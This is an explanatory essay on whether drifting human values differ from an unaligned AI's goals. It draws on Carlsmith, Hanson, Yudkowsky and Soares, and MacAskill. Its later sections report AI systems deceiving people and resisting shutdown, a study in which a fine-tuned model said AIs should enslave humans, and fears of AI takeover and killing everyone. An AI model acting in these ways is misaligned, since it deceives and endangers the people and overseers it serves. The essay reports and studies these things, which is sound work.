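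Hanson asked his Twitter followers about this, and most worried far more about AI than about future humans. They assumed that future humans would share more of their values than AI would, but he says they could hardly explain why. He also suspects that earlier generations would have voted against most later changes if they had foreseen them. He therefore fears that people will now stop progress by voting against it.

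Step 3 depends heavily on unproven assumptions. Even if economic growth speeds up that much, values may not change correspondingly faster, because wealth explains only part of how they have changed so far.

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, divides the argument into two claims, that future humans will be stranger than people expect and that AIs will be less strange. Hanson makes the second claim because he expects companies to design AIs for jobs that humans do now and laws to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued because an AI could do a human job without having human values, and laws may not protect people from AIs that hold most of the power.

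### Whether drift is a reason to relax

Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously. He replies that if values will drift until our descendants create a world that is worthless by our standards, even once we fully understand it, then anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer it. Hanson's comparison adds another worry but does not make AI any safer.

Hanson replies that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix their values in place for ever, so perhaps people today should leave their own descendants alone. Carlsmith thinks being glad is the wrong test, because almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If humanity accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had prevented their creation.

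A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they left later values alone. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson cannot easily use this argument, because he thinks competition, chance and economic growth changed values far more than reasoning did. He seems to believe both that the Greeks would be horrified by the present even after reflection and that we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be.

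Steering the future does not have to mean locking in present opinions. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone diverts it towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in strict moral rules. This doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about choosing other people's values like this, and thinks the unease deserves attention.

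Hanson's account of history also creates a problem for anyone who infers from past change that *reflected* values will be alien. If reasoning did little to change values, the record gives little evidence about where reflection leads. If reasoning did a great deal, many earlier people could presumably have followed it, so the later values would not have been alien to them on reflection. The inference also requires the claim that careful people with different starting points will reason their way to values that are worthless to one another.

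### How similar values come apart

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the usual reasons for thinking an AI's goals would produce a worthless world also apply to other people's goals. Those reasons depend on extreme optimisation, a search through everything physically possible for whatever scores highest by some standard. Two standards that favour the same ordinary choices can still lead to very different results in a search that wide.

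Physical strength is a mild example. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so either measure would do for choosing someone to help move a piano. But the person with the strongest arms in the world probably does not have the strongest grip.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks that moral views diverge far more in extreme cases than in ordinary ones. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But he says that utilitarianism taken to extremes would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religion would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone, and strict rules would make everyone a libertarian. He compares this to the trains around San Francisco. Passengers can take any line between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but further on the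 Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Alexander's examples are partly jokes, and few believers think God wants the cubes. A small calculation shows more precisely when extreme optimisation does damage. Suppose a ruler divides 100 units of resources between happiness (*h*) and new experiences (*n*), and two citizens score the result differently.

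Ann's score = h + 0.9n

Ben's score = h × n

At an even split, Ann and Ben would both welcome more of either good. Suppose Ann rules, but the law stops her from putting more than 60 of the 100 units into one good. She puts 60 into happiness and 40 into new experiences, which gives Ben 2,400 points, close to his maximum of 2,500. Without the law, she puts all 100 units into happiness and Ben's score falls to zero.

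Ben loses everything because he thinks happiness is worthless without new experiences. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about human values in general. He thinks losing any one of several things would empty the future of value. One of them is boredom, since people who never felt it might repeat a single perfect experience for ever. But if Ben's score were 0.9h + n, he would still get 90 of a possible 100 points from Ann's ideal world. Intense optimisation therefore ruins a world for someone only if their values have a particular structure, and it is unclear how many people's values do.

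### Are other people paperclippers?

Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to repeat the best possible experience forever, or to live in a machine that simulated a wonderful life. Yudkowsky seems to think that such a future would be almost worthless. If these friends still held their views after reflection, they would be "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, although they are human and move in similar circles.

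Carlsmith gives other examples of people who think alike but would do very different things with unlimited power. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so they would fill the universe with bliss. Negative utilitarians may read the same blogs, but they want only to prevent suffering and might prefer the universe empty. Two perfectly selfish people also have the same kind of goal, but each wants everything for themselves.

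The usual reasons for distrusting an AI's reflection also apply to people. Soares expects the first artificial minds to have many conflicting parts, and their final goals to depend on how each mind resolves those conflicts. Human minds also have conflicting parts. Yudkowsky adds that people and machines can correct false beliefs when their predictions fail, but nothing in the world corrects a bad goal. If there are no moral truths for reflection to find, people have this problem as much as machines do.

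Carlsmith does not conclude that most people are paperclippers. He questions the assumptions behind the reasoning because, taken far enough, it implies that a woman should distrust even her own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change her values slightly. One reader of the essay objected that if people with different values make the world worse for one another, ordinary population growth should be bad for everyone already alive, which seems wrong. This is a fair objection to a general fear of difference, but it does not address the case of a single ruler, because population growth does not give one person control of the universe.

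Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, separates two claims that such arguments often combine. The first is that people who start with slightly different values will still have different values after reflection. The second is that slightly different values, when optimised intensely, produce worlds that have little value by each other's standards. Both must be true for other people's ideal futures to seem as worthless to us as a world of paperclips. He doubts the strongest version of the first claim because he expects slightly different versions of one person to reach the same values quite often. He would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures "pretty great".

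He also points out that a little concern for other people's values could prevent most of the loss. In the example, if Ann moved 10 units from happiness to new experiences, she would lose 1 of her 100 points, and Ben's score would rise from zero to 900, more than a third of his maximum.

The historical cases cannot show how much of this would happen, because nobody in them had the power to remake the whole world. Medieval Europe had farms, markets and weddings partly because even the most devout ruler needed people to grow food and raise children. A believer who valued only worship and no longer needed farmers might build something much closer to Alexander's cubes. Comparing past societies with present ones may therefore understate how far apart their values would be if each could have exactly what it wanted.

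### Two walkers

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that agreement among people today is weak evidence that they would agree after much more reflection. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these help with nearly any goal. Once people have as much of both as they can use, they will have to decide what else they want. Someone who values pleasure might choose a state of uniform bliss with hardly any desires left, which might be worth very little to someone who values having and fulfilling desires.

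Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people have barely begun to reflect. Two walkers who leave the same spot and cover 10 metres must still be close together, whichever way they went. This is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If they walk in straight lines one degree apart, and each covers a distance *d*, the gap between them is:

gap = 2 × d × sin(0.5°)

The gap between the walkers is about 17 centimetres after 10 metres and about 2.8 kilometres after 100 miles, though neither has changed direction or made a mistake.

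Two people whose values differ will probably both reach a future they consider best if a wide range of futures qualifies, but at least one will miss if the range is very narrow. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the range is closer to narrow. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. A person who would be content with any future full of love, music and knowledge would accept a much wider range.

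The calculation assumes that the walkers keep going straight, never stop and ignore each other. A diagram in the essay instead shows reflection as a partly random walk, which would leave the walkers much closer together. If each walker turned in a new random direction every 10 metres, they would be about 1.6 kilometres apart on average after 100 miles, compared with about 200 kilometres if each chose one random direction at the start and kept to it.

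It also leaves out anything that might pull the walkers together. Suppose that over every 10 metres they stray another 17 centimetres apart, but also close a tenth of the gap they already had by talking to each other. The gap then stops growing at about 1.7 metres, however far they walk. Even a fairly weak pull can therefore keep people close, as long as it never stops and gets stronger as they move apart.

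Reflection might bring people's values closer together for several reasons. Many moral disagreements depend on factual ones, which evidence could settle. If there are moral truths, the arguments for them might persuade people from any starting point. Some experiences might also seem good to anyone who had them. The historical record contains some signs of convergence, since the Catholic bishops came to support religious freedom by reasoning from their Church's own principles, but Fitzhugh's reasoning took him in the opposite direction.

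Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three possibilities.

- Hardly anyone converges with anyone else.
- Humans converge with one another, but not with AIs or aliens.
- A fair share of humans, AIs and aliens all converge.

People who trust human reflection but not an AI's usually assume that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less likely than humans and AIs all converging, and less likely than humans not converging at all. In their view, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to exactly the same values, so convergence would need a cause outside human nature, which might also influence AIs. Their reasoning is persuasive if a good future requires exact agreement, but it is much less relevant to whether humans would find one another's futures worth having.

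People might not need to agree if they could trade. Suppose most people wanted a much better version of ordinary life, while a minority wanted as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach, and both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains are a more promising route to a very good future than agreement, although threats or a concentration of power could ruin them.

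### One species and its history

All the moral change in the historical record happened within one species. A baby taken from ancient Athens and raised in modern Stockholm would presumably grow up with roughly Swedish opinions, because she would have the same kind of brain as the other children. An AI has a different kind of mind as well as a different upbringing, so the moral differences between the two societies are limited evidence about what it would value.

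In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this might matter. They guess that early humans predicted what others would do by using their own brains as a model. When a woman sees a man drop a rock on his toe, she partly imagines it happening to her, and she winces. Yudkowsky and Soares think kindness grew out of accidental side effects like this. An AI does not start with a human brain or body, so it has to learn about pain as a fact about creatures unlike itself. It could learn this very well without wincing when someone is hurt.

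They also think kindness depended on particular events in human history. They doubt that slavery would have ended as it did without the Christian belief that God made everyone, and they expect another species would have responded differently to the same events. The history of abolition supports them in part, because the first organised movement grew out of the Quakers' religious arguments. But the Greek orator Alcidamas objected to all slavery more than three centuries before Christianity began, so opposition to slavery did not require Christianity, even if the organised movement did.

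If kindness depended on so many accidents, past moral progress and a careful upbringing give us little reason to expect an AI to become kind. Human kindness also looks less secure in that case. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced technology to let people redesign their own minds, and those people's descendants might then lose the psychology that Athenians and Swedes share.

### Strange descendants and an unaligned AI

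Yudkowsky and Soares do not want the future to look like the present. Soares expects the best possible future to be unrecognisable, and hopes for descendants whose goals would baffle him. But he thinks an AI built by anything like current methods would most likely leave the universe almost worthless, and that a randomly chosen alien species would make much better use of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders such as humans. They still consider kindness much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to predict text and solve artificial problems, because aliens would have evolved and may have lived in groups that needed some form of cooperation.

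Critics often ask whose values an AI should have, given that humans disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning more facts would settle only some disagreements. Facts helped with leaded petrol because politicians of all kinds opposed causing brain damage in children. But their main fear is that an AI will kill everyone, and they think a large majority of people would choose for life on Earth to continue, whatever their other disagreements.

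Their answer addresses a different danger from the one Hanson raises. Drifting human values might eventually produce a world that people today would consider worthless, but drift does not require anyone to kill the people alive now. Hanson thinks this difference is smaller than it looks. If cultures begin to change as much in ten years as they now do in a thousand, today's people may have to live among much more powerful descendants who do not share their values. He hopes older generations could retire and live off their investments, but he does not think anyone can be sure they could.

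### What AI systems learn from human writing

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme example because, as Carlsmith notes, human values and a desire for paperclips have so little in common that even weakly pursuing one produces almost none of the other. Developers today try to make their systems helpful, harmless and honest. A system that ended up with slightly wrong ideas of helpfulness and honesty might still behave acceptably unless it had a great deal of power.

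Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to expect AI goals to be closer to human values. AI systems first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they probably understand ideas such as honesty before developers start to shape their behaviour. Developers can then at least try to give a system goals based on concepts it already has, whereas evolution could not have made early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes.

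Carlsmith accepts that understanding an idea is different from caring about it. A paperclip maximiser could know exactly what honesty is and lie whenever lying produced more paperclips. But the AI researcher Katja Grace has questioned how likely such complete failures are. She points out that a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave it out.

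Carlsmith wrote this essay in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He observed that AI systems that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for understandable reasons, such as finishing a task. He had not yet seen a worrying case of an AI pursuing a truly strange long-term goal, but he warned that this could change quickly.

Research on the values that AI systems express gives this view some support. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined about 308,000 conversations in which Claude had to do more than supply facts. It identified 3,307 different values in Claude's answers, and the most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. These are all recognisably human values, although they are more typical of work than of family life. The researchers worked for Anthropic and used Claude to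 identify the values, so the study is not independent evidence about what Claude cares about.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reported more disturbing results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to calculate how much the models valued each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, which its developers are unlikely to have intended. Most people would find this abhorrent, but valuing lives by nationality is a familiar human failing, unlike indifference to everything humans care about.

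In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of the unrelated questions it was asked, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. These answers sound like a film villain's, which suggests that the model had learned the role from human stories. They also show that a narrow change in training can easily bring out the worst of what a model has learned.

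The disagreements between talkie and GPT-5.5 suggest that a model's moral judgements also depend heavily on whose writing it learned from.

All of these studies measure words or simple choices, and a system might express human values without having human motives. Carlsmith compares this to programs that recognise cats in photographs. They are usually right, but altered pictures that would not fool a human can fool them, so they must recognise cats in some other way. He finds it plausible that the underlying motives of AI systems will be just as foreign. He thinks people might safely use such a system if it followed instructions and let them correct it, but should not let it decide the whole future by itself.

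### A past society, reflected values and an AI's goal

Suppose a woman alive today has to judge three worlds. One is governed by the values of a past society, another by what humans would value after reflection, and the third by the goal of an AI whose makers failed to give it the values they intended.

| | A past society's values | Reflected human values | An unaligned AI's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
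| Does she share basic values with it? | Yes, many, such as family, courage and fairness, though often with different weights | Probably many, though intense optimisation might remove some | None, for a paperclip maximiser; perhaps some, for a system that learned from human writing |
| Would she accept it on reflection? | Parts of it, but probably not slavery or the killing of heretics | Her own reflected values, by definition; other people's, perhaps | Not paperclips; other goals would depend on what the AI wanted |
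| Do her own people survive? | Usually, unless that society wants their land or labour | Probably, though a few views would replace them | Probably not, if the AI is powerful and they are in its way |

A person would accept her own reflected values only after reflecting. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that many people would find their reflected selves alien and refuse to follow their advice. Some arguments might also take far too long to explain, and they give the example of trying to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters. His failure to see the point would show only how much he had to learn first. But a person might reject the values of a past society or an AI however long she thought, so the two may differ less in this respect than one would expect.

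A modern person would have much more in common with ancient Athens than with a solar system of paperclips. She might hate how Athens treated slaves and women, but she could still find friends, children, jokes and music there. The solar system of paperclips would have no friends, children, jokes or music. The goals of an AI that learned from human writing could fall anywhere between these two cases, and studies of what such systems say cannot yet show where.

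Shared values do not guarantee survival. Romans and Carthaginians both loved their children, admired courage and sacrificed to gods, but in 146 BC the Romans destroyed Carthage, killed much of its population and sold the survivors into slavery. Conversely, people who think each other's religion is false live safely side by side in many countries, partly because neither group could easily destroy the other. Carlsmith suggests that people have always relied on limits on each other's power, and have rarely had to find out what their neighbours would do without them. He does not think a balance of power among several AIs would protect humans if none of the AIs cared about them, because humans might have almost nothing to bargain with.
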